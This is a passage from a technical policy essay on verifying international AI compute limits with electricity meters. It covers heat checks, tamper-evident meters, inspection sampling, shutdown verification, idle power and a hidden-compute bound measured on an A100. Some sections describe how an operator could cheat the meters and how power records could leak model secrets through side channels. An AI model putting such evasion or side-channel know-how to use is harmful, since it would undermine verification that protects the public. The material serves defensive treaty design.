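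Heat provides a more independent check. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, whether it came from the grid, a generator or a battery. For water cooling, the relation is

heat removed = mass of water per second × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

The example site's computing equipment draws about 88 MW. If the cooling water warms by 10°C, the site has to pump about 2,100 kilograms of it per second to carry away the heat. Inspectors could measure the water's flow and its temperature on the way in and out, calculate the heat removed, and compare that with the meter readings. They would notice the extra heat if the site were running more chips on an unmetered 10 MW generator.

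Measuring the heat carried away by cooling water would not reveal a few hundred hidden chips. At a site giving off just under 100 MW of heat, an error of 0.2°C in a 10°C temperature rise changes the estimate by 2%, or nearly 2 MW. Many sites also cool partly with air, which is harder to measure than water in a pipe, and heat takes time to leave the building. Baker and colleagues propose using heat and cooling measurements as a sanity check on power readings, which seems about right.

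### Protecting the meter from the operator

An operator who wanted a lower reading could replace the meter, alter it, or feed it a false signal. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier installs and owns the meter, that interference would leave visible traces, and that the verifier chooses the specification. If the operator chose the specification, it could pick a meter that averages each reading over too long a period, which would hide the pattern that distinguishes training from inference even without tampering.

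A tamper-evident housing shows that someone has opened it, whereas a tamper-proof one would prevent interference or disable the device. Baker and colleagues consider tamper-proof housings much harder to build, and would rely on tamper-evident ones with routine inspection of a random sample. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes one way to make a tamper-evident housing. The manufacturer embeds the electronics in clear resin containing scattered reflective particles and records their positions. Anyone who cuts into the resin would have to reproduce the same random pattern to hide the cut.

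The MIRI study also gives the standard formula for deciding how many devices to inspect. If a fraction p of the devices has a flaw, and every inspection of a flawed device finds it, then inspecting n devices at random finds at least one flaw with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Inspectors need to examine 59 meters to have a 95% chance of catching an operator who has altered 5% of them. If the operator has altered only 1%, they need to examine 299 of the roughly 2,200 rack meters at the example site. Altering 1% of the rack meters would hide only about 700 chips, so even fairly light inspection makes large-scale tampering risky. These figures assume that inspectors recognize an altered meter when they examine it, which is the weak point of the calculation.

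Cankaya doubts that assumption. He thinks nobody is likely to solve the problem of detecting tampering on unguarded hardware soon, if ever, when the adversary is a highly capable state whose abilities are partly unknown. Such a state can buy or build copies of the device and practice in secret until its method leaves no trace. He would therefore keep the verification equipment under physical watch, using cameras, sensors or guards of mixed backgrounds, and treat seals as only one layer of defense. His looks like the safer assumption for a treaty between rivals, but it weakens the case for metering as a cheap and unobtrusive method, since the meter would need permanent surveillance or guards.

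The tamper-proof cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not commercially available, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The paper suggests an off-the-shelf security camera, the Axis Q6078-E, which has a built-in security chip and digital certificates. The camera's documentation does not confirm that it embeds the time in its images. Inspectors would want those timestamps when comparing video with gaps in a meter's log.

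A state trying to cheat secretly has to succeed every time, which gives the verifier an advantage that both Cankaya and the MIRI study build on. An ordinary attacker can keep trying until something works, but a treaty member caught once may lose the benefit of the whole scheme. The verifier can combine several imperfect defenses, as long as a cheater cannot defeat them all at once.

### Protecting the operator from the meter

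The operator, meanwhile, fears that a foreign government's device could be used for spying or sabotage. The risk depends heavily on how the device is attached. A clamp around a cable does not interrupt the current, so a faulty or malicious one cannot easily stop the machines. A device inserted between a chip and its power supply carries the current, so it could shut the chip down.

Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same meter, with a public design that is as simple as possible and perhaps jointly developed. The operator could watch the meters being manufactured and assembled, scan the finished ones, and take a random sample apart. The meters would have no internet connection, which would make it hard for them to send data out and would prevent the verifier from sending a command to thousands of them at once.

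Teardowns reassure the operator less than they reassure the verifier. An altered rack meter hides at most 32 chips, so hiding many chips would take many altered meters, and the sampling formula works well against widespread tampering. But the operator may worry about a single device, because one hidden transmitter might be enough to steal something valuable. If one of 2,200 meters contained a transmitter, taking 59 apart would find it less than 3% of the time. The operator's main protection therefore has to come from limiting what any meter can transmit, whatever is inside it.

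Cankaya argues that neither side should trust a digital device the other side made, even after inspecting it, because modern chips are too complex for inspectors to rule out a hidden function. He would let the sides share analog components, which both can examine, but would have processors from separate supply chains do the same digital work and compare the results. This approach would be fairly easy to apply to a power meter. Both sides could inspect one simple current sensor, and its signal could go to two recorders, one made by each side. If the logs disagreed, both sides would know at once, although they would still have to find out which recorder was wrong.

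Baker and colleagues would have inspectors collect the meter readings from logs on site, under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. Harack and colleagues think such visits reveal little that is sensitive, because a person walking through a data center mostly sees the building, the machines and the connections between them, which are what the inspector came to check. But they advise states not to put military equipment in the same building as AI chips. Reading the logs only during visits also delays detection. If inspectors come once a month, a violation could be several weeks old before anyone looks at the log.

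### What a power record could reveal

Harack and colleagues write that a site's overall power use reveals very little about its computations. A monthly total does show roughly how busy the site was. Readings every few seconds would show more about the business, such as when customers are active, how often machines fail, and perhaps when a large training run starts and ends. Vercellino and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose even their loads, because they regard them as sensitive business information.

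Measurements taken close to a chip pose a more serious security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the architecture and even the parameters of neural networks. Some models send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, and other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts were active. These attacks targeted individual chips or models, whereas a site-level meter mixes the signals of thousands of chips. They still give operators a good reason to resist chip-level sensors.

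The same detail makes a sensor useful to the verifier. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that even fine-grained power data could not reliably show what kind of work was running. Gargiulo and Kulp have since sorted recordings from their H200 into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using a probe that took 10 million readings a second. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, because most of the informative signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, so an agreement could use the slower rate.

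Information theory puts a ceiling on what a record can contain. The MIRI study uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem to limit secret communication out of a data center, and the same formula applies to a meter:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the maximum number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies that the meter records (at most half its number of readings per second), and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If that ratio is 1,000, the maximum is about 50 bits a second with ten readings a second, and about 50 million with 10 million readings a second. A monthly energy total for the example site, to the nearest kilowatt-hour, fits in 27 bits.

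The ceiling matters because somebody could deliberately send information through the meter. The MIRI study cites an experiment in which software sent about 1,000 bits a second down a power line by varying how hard a processor worked. A verifier who had already planted such software in a data center could use the meter's log to get secrets out. At 50 bits a second, copying a large model would take centuries, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds, so slow readings do little to protect short secrets.

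The operator could install filters on the power cables between the chips and the meter. According to the MIRI study, filters built to government security standards are already on the market and typically let through only frequencies up to the kilohertz range. The meter would still pick up the once-a-second rhythm of training, but signals above the kilohertz range would not reach it, even if it contained hidden electronics. The study estimates that the parts for its whole set of defenses, including the filters, would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. Filters would not suit a verifier who wanted the detailed signals that Gargiulo and Kulp used, because the probe would have to sit on the chips' side of the filter.

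Another option is to keep the detailed record on site and release only a result. A trusted computer beside the meter could report whether the month's energy was within the limit, or whether it found a pattern that looked like training. This protects the operator, but the verifier can't apply a better test later. Cankaya's design for network data avoids this problem by having the operator keep the full record and give the verifier only a cryptographic commitment to it, as in the schemes of Harack and colleagues. For a power log, the verifier could later pick some hours at random, or the hours around a suspicious event, and ask to have those analyzed in a secure room. The operator would have to store the logs safely for years, and losing them would look suspicious.

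### Which of these devices exist

Standard electricity meters exist, and states could fit them at the grid connection and on the main cables almost immediately. Meters on distribution units are ordinary equipment too. But the parties lack meters that both sides have vetted and that reliably show tampering. Baker and colleagues say that someone still has to design suitable sensors or identify existing ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for security devices attached to AI hardware, lists a tamper-evident enclosure first among its four projects for future work.

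The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used is a working chip-level prototype, but it does not respond to steady current or to changes slower than 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure total energy or detect a pattern that repeats once a second. It can indicate what kind of work a chip is doing, but a verifier would need a second instrument to estimate how much. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and they add that real use would require tamper-resistant equipment and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

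Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger test, now under way, that involves fitting verification equipment to two servers with 16 H100s in total at a government-funded research institute in Europe. A circuit board that starts before the rest of the server will sign the power readings cryptographically. The signature can show that nobody changed a reading after the board recorded it, but not that the sensor measured the right current. An independent team will try to defeat the system, including by faking power readings, and the partners have committed to publishing the results even if they are bad.

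Lucid Computing aims to estimate computation from power with an error of at most 10%. That would be useful progress, but 10% of a month's computing at the example site is enough for about seven runs of 10^24 operations. The company says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices and ensuring that installers have fitted them correctly.

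There is also no evidence from a full-size data center. Kimpson and colleagues base their results for facility-level meters on simulated power. They plan to measure real training across many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. They regard claims about what reaches an outside meter as predictions until someone records power at the chips and the facility input simultaneously.

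## Can a meter confirm that a site is switched off or below a power limit?

A shutdown rule is the easiest to check with a meter because the verifier knows in advance that no power should reach the AI chips. Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues makes shutdown the fallback for chips whose use nobody can verify, which could affect many sites in the years before on-chip monitoring matures.

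A meter on the supply cable makes up for some weaknesses of inspectors and cameras because it continuously measures the power drawn by all the racks behind it. An inspector can see open breakers and unplugged cables but cannot watch the example site's 2,200 racks at once. A camera can record a hall day and night, but it does not show whether current is flowing, and an operator can disable a server's indicator lights.

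A meter reads zero for an empty rack as well as for one that is switched off, so it would not show whether someone had moved the chips to another building. Baker and colleagues propose cameras partly to help ensure that nobody diverts chips or tampers with the verification equipment. Inspectors would also have to keep looking for generators, batteries and cables that bypass the meter.

Meter accuracy matters less when a site is switched off than when it is running. Calibration error is proportional to the true power, so a meter that reads 1% low at full load still correctly reads zero when the site draws no power. The smallest load that the meter can register matters more.

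The speed of reporting matters more, because the example site could perform 10^24 operations within ten hours of being switched back on. A log that inspectors collect once a month would reveal a restart far too late. The meter could instead send an alarm whenever the power rose above a set level. An operator would have less reason to object to this alarm than to live readings from a working site, since it reveals only whether the site is off.

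### Off, idle and working

"Off" has to mean disconnected from the electricity supply. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) does not even model a full shutdown, because modern clusters keep their voltage regulators, memory and chip-to-chip connections energized at all times. It represents the power of a group of chips as

power = idle power + (peak power − idle power) × s

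where s is the group's computing speed as a fraction of its maximum. When s is zero, the chips do no useful work but still draw their idle power. An operator who merely stopped every job would not have switched the site off.

Idle power isn't fixed either. Kimpson and colleagues measured one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, in five idle conditions. It drew as little as 62.9 watts when cold, before any program had started, and as much as 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Its draw then fell to 76.5 watts over the next few measurements. A meter measures only the power drawn, not which idle condition the chip is in.

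Chips can also stay at a raised idle power for much longer. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 Nvidia chips every second for a month. They found that a chip with a program loaded but no work to do draws far more power than a chip with no program loaded. In one job, an L40S chip drew about 110 watts in the first state and 35 watts in the second. When they extended a pause in the work to about 34 minutes, the power was still raised.

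It is easy to tell from a single chip's power draw whether it is idle or working. Vercellino and colleagues measured 696 watts for an H100 under a stress test, almost ten times its idle draw. But small differences in idle draw add up over a whole site. If the idle draw of the example site's 71,000 chips varied as much as the A100's did, two readings taken while every chip was idle could differ by 2.4 MW. Taking an H100 from idle to full load adds about 620 watts, so a 2.4 MW difference could also come from 3,800 chips working at full load. Those chips would perform 10^24 operations in about eight days.

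Estimates for whole servers differ even more. The four-chip servers that Vercellino and colleagues tested drew 420 watts when idle, or 12% of their rated power. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes 20%, based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Industry experts consulted for the report said the share could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, where operators may change the power settings so that servers respond faster. A chip architect confirmed the 20% figure but did not confirm that it would hold once customers managed the hardware.

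| State of the example site | Power of the computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Full load | 88 MW |
| Idle at 50% of rated power | 44 MW |
| Idle at 20% of rated power | 18 MW |
| Idle at 12% of rated power | 11 MW |
| AI servers disconnected | Only storage, network and ordinary computers |

Because the range is so wide, a verifier can't use the chip register to calculate how much power an idle site should draw. An agreement that relies on meters should therefore require chips to be switched off, not just idle.

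### What a shut site still draws

After the operator disconnects the AI servers, lighting and security systems still draw power. Storage systems may also stay on to keep data available, and ordinary computers in the same building may be serving other customers. Transformers also lose some energy whenever they are connected.

Epoch AI estimates that at a site built around GB200 systems and running at its peak, the AI chips use about 40% of the power and the rest of the servers 22%. Network switches and management computers outside the servers use 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for the remaining 29%. At a 100 MW site with this breakdown, the switches and management computers would draw about 9 MW if the operator left them on. Most of them aren't needed once the servers are off, so the verifier could reasonably ask the operator to turn them off too.

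The power used for cooling should fall as the equipment produces less heat. Smith and colleagues estimate that cooling and electrical losses add 14.5% to the consumption of the computing equipment at an average AI site. At that rate, storage equipment drawing 2 MW would need only about 0.3 MW more, though a large site running at a small fraction of its design load would probably be less efficient. If the cooling plant at a supposedly shut site were still drawing 10 MW, inspectors would have good reason to ask what equipment was producing the heat.

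The power used by ordinary computers is the hardest to allow for, because it can legitimately change from hour to hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests avoiding this problem by having data centers that are used only for AI, and rates this as highly feasible within one to two years.

### How small the unexplained load must be

Suppose the example site should be off but the meter shows 1 MW, which is 1% of full load. Storage and pumps might be drawing that power, but so could about 710 H100s at 1.4 kW per chip. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 41 days. If they used 8-bit numbers and ran at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, they would need 16 days.

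| Unexplained load | Share of full load | H100s it could run | Time to 10^24, 16-bit at 40% | Time to 10^24, 8-bit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1% | 710 | 41 days | 16 days |
| 110 kW | 0.11% | 79 | 1 year | 5 months |
| 22 kW | 0.02% | 16 | 5 years | 2 years |

The last row matches the draft's threshold for clusters that states must declare, which is 16 H100s. If negotiators accept that much computing outside declared facilities, they might accept the same uncertainty inside one that is shut down. A tolerance of around 100 kW would be more practical. A forbidden training run would still take several months at that power, which would give inspectors time to look for the cause of the remaining power draw. A site that is "99% off" would still draw far too much power to meet either tolerance.

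The tolerance should also be set as a fixed number of kilowatts rather than as a percentage of the site's power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the largest AI data centers are approaching 1,000 MW. One percent of that is 10 MW, enough to run about 7,100 H100s, which would perform 10^24 operations in four days.

The total reading does not have to be this low if the verifier can explain it. If a site draws 5 MW for storage and inspectors know the storage load to within 1%, only 50 kW is uncertain. If they know it only to within 20%, 1 MW is uncertain and the reading is of little use. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by listing the equipment on each remaining circuit and briefly switching that equipment off to see how far the reading falls.

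Metering the AI circuits separately would make a shutdown much easier to confirm. Each of the roughly 35 cables that feed the example site's computing halls could have a meter, and during a shutdown those meters should read zero however much power storage and the rest of the building use. This works only if the AI servers have their own cables, so a mixed site might need rewiring. The operator would also have to disconnect whole servers, because the AI chips and ordinary processors in a server usually share a power supply.

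An operator could still move a few AI servers onto a storage circuit. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kW, which would be easy to miss on a circuit carrying 2 MW but fairly obvious on one carrying 50 kW. The remaining circuits should therefore be small, and inspectors should visit the rooms they supply. For new buildings, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

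### Why a fixed limit in megawatts loosens

An agreement that limits a site's power but lets the chips keep working must specify the period over which power is averaged. If a limit of 20 MW applied to the monthly average, the example site could run at its full 100 MW for about six days and then shut down for the rest of the month. A limit on the average over a few minutes would prevent that.

The limit restricts how fast a site can compute but does not cap the size of a training run. At the example's rate, 20 MW supports about 14,000 H100s, which would reach 10^24 operations in only two days, so a limit of this size could not replace a shutdown under the draft's thresholds. It would delay much larger runs for longer. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent training runs for leading language models at around 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take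 about 41 days at the example site's full load and 205 days at 20 MW.

These times would shrink as chips improved. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes the same trend as a doubling every two years. If it continues, the computing speed that a fixed limit allows after t years is

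speed after t years = speed today × 1.4^t

The table applies this to a site that is limited to 20 MW and whose operator always uses the newest chips. It assumes that the rest of the site becomes more efficient at the same rate as the chips.

| Years after the agreement | Operations per second at 20 MW | Time to 10^26 operations | Limit that would keep the original speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 × 10^18 | 205 days | 20 MW |
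| 1 | 7.9 × 10^18 | 146 days | 14 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 104 days | 10 MW |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 38 days | 3.7 MW |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 7 days | 0.7 MW |

After about five years, the 20 MW site would compute as fast as the 100 MW site does today. Better training methods would weaken the limit further. If the computation needed for a given capability also fell by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the amount of effective training possible under the limit would grow about fourfold each year.

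The draft's restrictions on research into more efficient chips would slow gains in hardware efficiency, but operators could still replace old chips with better ones that already exist. They could also run their current chips more efficiently. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that changes in voltage can alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, so an operator with spare chips could run more of them at a lower voltage and do more computation within the same 20 MW.

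One response would be to cut the limit by 29% each year, which would cancel out a 40% improvement. But this would punish an operator who kept the same chips, since a fixed stock of H100s would lose 29% of its permitted computing every year. It seems better to calculate the limit from the chips actually at the site:

power limit = permitted operations per second × power per chip ÷ operations per second per chip

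If a site replaced its H100s with chips that had twice the performance per watt, its limit would then fall from 20 MW to 10 MW. The technical body could recalculate the limits each time states updated their chip registers. If it also capped operations per second directly, a power limit could serve as an outside check on that cap. The check would be rough because a site could run some undeclared computation without the power reading revealing it, up to a maximum called the hidden-compute bound.

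### What a limit would cost permitted uses

A limit on total power applies to both inference and training. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, 100 MW could support about 4 billion messages a day and 20 MW about 800 million. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks, use much more energy per request, so a limit would restrict them sooner.

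How much a power limit disrupts an inference service depends on when people use it, because operators build inference sites for their busiest hours. Smith and colleagues assume that AI servers used for inference will run at about 20% of their capability on average in 2030. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at an inference site rated at 1 MW, excluding cooling. With 40% of its servers busy on average, the site drew 0.39 MW on average and 0.80 MW at its peak. A limit of 0.8 MW would not have affected its users, but would barely have restricted training. A limit of 0.4 MW, roughly the site's average draw, would have forced the operator to slow down or refuse requests at busy times.

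In the same simulation, the site missed its response-time target more often as spare capacity shrank. It missed the target for about 3% of requests when 60% of the servers were busy on average, and for about 15% when 80% were busy. Operators could move work that can wait, such as processing a batch of documents, to quieter hours, but they have less room to delay requests from people waiting for an answer.

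Operators could recover some of the lost capacity by wasting less power on idle chips. Lei and colleagues replayed records of real requests to commercial AI services and found that chips used between 7% and 65% of their energy while loaded but inactive. In one test with eight chips, concentrating the requests on fewer chips cut energy use by 44% but raised the 95th-percentile response time by at least 80%.

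## How much computation can a meter reading confirm?

To check a compute cap, a verifier has to convert energy into operations. Baker and colleagues give the basic formula, which multiplies power by efficiency at each moment and adds up the results:

operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

Here P(t) is the chips' power in watts at time t, e(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule, and the integral covers the period under review. If both were constant, the formula would reduce to multiplying power, operations per joule and time. A chip that draws 400 watts and performs 500 billion operations per joule does 2 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.7 × 10^19 a day.

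A good meter measures P(t) but not e(t). Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier estimate e(t) from reference tests and from observations such as the chips' temperature, cooling and wear. In 2025 they thought small margins of error might be feasible for any given type of work. Mauricio Baker then joined Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham in studying what happens when the operator tries to cheat, and their results were much less encouraging.

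### Why energy per operation varies

Baker and colleagues divide a chip's power use into three parts: executing operations, moving data, and leakage, the current that flows whether or not the chip is computing. The energy for executing operations depends on the number format and on the numbers themselves. The energy for moving data depends on how much data each operation needs, and leakage depends on how thoroughly the chip switches off unused circuits. Power use also depends on clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second. A faster clock gives proportionally more operations per second, but power rises by a larger proportion, partly because the chip needs a higher voltage.

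The, values a chip processes have a large effect on how much energy it uses. Transistors use energy when they switch, and they switch less when the same values repeat. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on training software, cites an experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues in which an Nvidia A100 multiplied tables of the same size, filled with either fixed or random values. With random values, the chip drew 67% more power and ran 4% slower, so each operation took about 74% more energy. A later study by Gregersen and colleagues found power differences approaching 40%, with almost no change in speed. A verifier who knew exactly how many operations a chip had performed would still need to know something about the data to predict the energy used.

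Operators also have commercial reasons to change the clock speed. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tested lower clock speeds at Nvidia on a kind of training in which a model alternately generates answers and learns from them. On H100s, this cut the chips' energy per token (a word or piece of a word) by as much as 28%, while slowing the training by only 0.4%. On the newer GB200s, the largest saving they reported was 14%, with a similarly small slowdown. Part of the saving came from chips that were waiting for other chips, so the energy per operation changed by less than these figures suggest. But a verifier still faces the same problem, because at the lower clock speeds a given amount of energy covers about 39% more training on the H100s and 17% more on the GB200s.

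Software can change the amount of computation without changing the power that chips draw. *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in AI training, compared two versions of a program that divides a model among chips. With the newer version, the chips' average clock speed was about 25% higher, but they drew the same power.

The verifier also has to know which operations count under the rule. During training, chips often repeat calculations because this takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator may be honest and not be counting the repeats, but the chips still used energy for them. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of executed to necessary operations. A cap that allowed no repeats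 would make training substantially less efficient. Inference normally involves no such repeats, so the problem mostly concerns training.

Baker and colleagues think a verifier may be able to infer only a list of possible operation counts from a reading. For example, the chips might have performed one number of operations if they were training in a certain configuration and another if they were running inference. The operator would then have to show the results of one of these workloads.

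### An error budget for undeclared work

In their study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues calculate the hidden-compute bound, β, which is the most undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's peak capacity over the same period. If β is 0.1, the machine could have done undeclared work equal to a tenth of its peak capacity without the reading showing it.

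The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect. It also assumes that the verifier has confirmed by other means, such as re-running some of the work, that the declared computation really took place. The energy on the meter then has three parts:

E = (energy of declared work) + (energy of undeclared work) + (overhead)

The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared but has only a range for the energy that each of them took, and another range for overhead such as idle draw. An honest operator could be at the top of both ranges. To avoid accusing that operator falsely, the verifier has to accept any reading up to

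E = (declared operations × highest energy per operation) + (highest overhead)

If the true energy of the declared work and the true overhead were both at the bottom of their ranges, undeclared work could account for the difference. Dividing this difference by the least energy that an undeclared operation can take gives the largest number of operations that could fit inside it. As a share of the machine's peak capacity, the result is

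β_energy = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_min

where

- h is the declared work as a share of the machine's peak capacity
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation
- ΔP₀ is the width of the overhead range, in watts
- F_max is the machine's peak speed in the declared number format, in operations per second
- r_min is the least energy that an undeclared operation can take

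The machine must also have time for the undeclared work. Declared work equal to a share h of peak capacity occupies the machine for at least that share of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If undeclared work could run in a format that is γ times as fast as the declared one, the most that would fit is (1 − h) × γ. The bound is the smaller of the two limits:

β = the smaller of β_energy and (1 − h) × γ

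As the declared work grows, one limit rises because the energy total becomes more uncertain, and the other falls because the machine has less free time. At full declared use, β is zero because the machine has no free time left. β is largest at the value of h where the two limits are equal, and Kimpson and colleagues quote that worst case because the operator decides how much work to run and declare.

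β can be greater than 1, which looks odd for a share of capacity. Peak capacity here means capacity in the declared format. An A100 runs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit peak speed, so if half of its time is free it could perform as many 8-bit operations as it could perform 16-bit operations in the whole period.

### Measurements on an A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured the terms of this formula on a single A100. In the main experiment, the chip repeatedly multiplied tables of numbers with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion, so dividing the measured energy by the total number of operations gives the energy per operation. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two ways of storing the data and six patterns of numbers, and read the energy from the chip's own counter.

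Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers in a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible. A kilowatt-hour is enough for about 4.6 × 10^18 operations at the lowest energy per operation and 1.8 × 10^17 at the highest. A verifier who knows only the total energy could therefore be wrong about the number of operations by a factor of about 25.

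| Source of variation | Factor between highest and lowest energy per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 | Measured |
| Where the data is stored | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage and clock speed | About 1.5 | Estimated from device physics |

The storage factor is small because multiplying large tables involves a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data. Kimpson and colleagues expect it to be considerably larger for work that spends more of its time moving data, so the 1.04 may not apply to such work. They could not measure the effect of voltage because they could not set the clock speed on the computing cluster they used.

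Number format matters most, and the verifier might be able to check it for declared work. When Kimpson and colleagues considered only 16-bit operations, the range narrowed to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, which they use as r_low and r_high.

The overhead estimate uses idle measurements of the same chip, which ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Widening this range by 5% at each end to allow for error in the chip's counter makes its width, ΔP₀, 41.2 watts.

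In the experiment to measure r_min, the chip ran the same job in a series of ten-second periods, with different amounts of extra work added. Energy use rose almost exactly linearly, by 0.53 picojoules for each extra 8-bit operation and 0.77 for each extra 16-bit operation. These figures are lower than the averages from the main experiment because they exclude idle power, which the chip would have drawn anyway. For 8-bit operations, r_min is set at 0.51 picojoules, the bottom of the statistical margin of error.

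The A100's published peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the worst case comes when the declared work takes up 42% of peak capacity. The budget is then:

- Uncertainty in declared work: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90
- Uncertainty in overhead: 41.2 ÷ (312 × 0.51) ≈ 0.26, with the trillions cancelling out
- Total that the energy allows: about 1.16
- Total that free time allows: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

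The bound is therefore 1.16, so even with a perfect meter, a confirmed declaration and a known number format, the verifier could not rule out more undeclared work than the chip could do at its 16-bit peak. Most of the uncertainty comes from the declared work, but the overhead alone contributes 0.26. β is also 0.26 for a chip with no declared work, which is another reason for a shutdown rule to require disconnecting chips rather than just leaving them idle.

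The worst case of 42% is close to the 40% of peak speed that the example site assumes for ordinary work, and the formula gives 1.11 at that level. The formula treats the other 60% as free time, but in practice a chip may spend much of it waiting for data or other chips. A verifier who knew how long the declared work took, as well as how many operations it involved, could rule out some of this supposed free time.

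The bound is deliberately pessimistic in other ways too. It combines the lowest energy for declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest energy for undeclared work, although possibly no real job could reach all three at once. Multiplying 8-bit zeros, which sets r_min, produces nothing useful. The bound also uses the manufacturer's peak speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues achieved on the chip, 1.16 would fall to 0.91.

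They therefore tested how much undeclared work could actually escape notice. They compared pairs of runs that had the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, but only one run in each pair contained undeclared operations. The verifier's test accepted runs with undeclared work equal to 19%, 29% and finally 41% of the chip's peak capacity. In the 41% run, the declared work took up about 22% of capacity, for which the formula gives a bound of 72%.

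The worst case for this chip is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16. I put more weight on the lower figure as evidence that metering alone is weak, because it comes from actual runs. Even an undetected 41% is far too much for almost any compute cap.

### What would lower the bound

A verifier can narrow the budget by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues add these conditions one at a time, so each result depends on all the conditions added up to that point.

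The biggest improvement comes from re-running the declared work on the verifier's own machines and measuring the energy used. The re-run uses the real numbers, so the verifier no longer has to allow for every possible set. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules shrinks to the difference between the two sets of machines. Three other A100s gave results within 2–3% of the first. Kimpson and colleagues assume a slightly larger difference of 0.05 picojoules, which lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.34. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54.

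This works only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. Otherwise the re-run might take place at a different voltage from the original, which would change the energy per operation. The bound would then stay near 1, so re-running the work would have achieved very little. Kimpson and colleagues describe three ways to observe or fix the clock speed:

- the chip could report it with a cryptographic proof that the report is genuine
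- the facility could lock it under the terms of the agreement
- an antenna beside the rack could pick up the chips' electromagnetic emissions

According to them, nobody can deploy any of the three today. The antenna would be the most useful addition to a meter, because it would not rely on the operator's hardware or software. A verifier who knew the clock speed could also work out the voltage. The 0.34 figure also requires some knowledge of where the chips keep their data, which a power meter doesn't provide either.

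The bound falls further if we assume that the undeclared work is useful AI computation, which takes more energy per operation than multiplying zeros. To measure how much more, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, on real text, with most of its arithmetic converted to 8-bit numbers. In the two configurations they tested, each additional operation took 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules, about five or six times as much as the operations that use the least energy. If undeclared work must take at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, the bound falls to 0.071.

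No meter can confirm that assumption, because the verifier doesn't know what the undeclared work is. Kimpson and colleagues say that their two configurations do not set a minimum for all useful computation. They do not consider 8-bit training a practical route to an advanced model, so a milder assumption is that undeclared training would use 16-bit numbers. That would lower the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66, and the bound with re-running from 0.34 to 0.23.

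The last reduction in the bound comes from the overhead. A chip that works throughout the period cannot have the low idle draw of a cold chip that has not yet started a program. Excluding the cold state narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound to 0.059. Uncertainty about the overhead makes up about 70% of what remains. Measuring the overhead directly with a trusted on-site instrument would lower the bound to about 0.030.

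The table converts these bounds into time at the example site, whose 71,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 7.0 × 10^19 operations a second.

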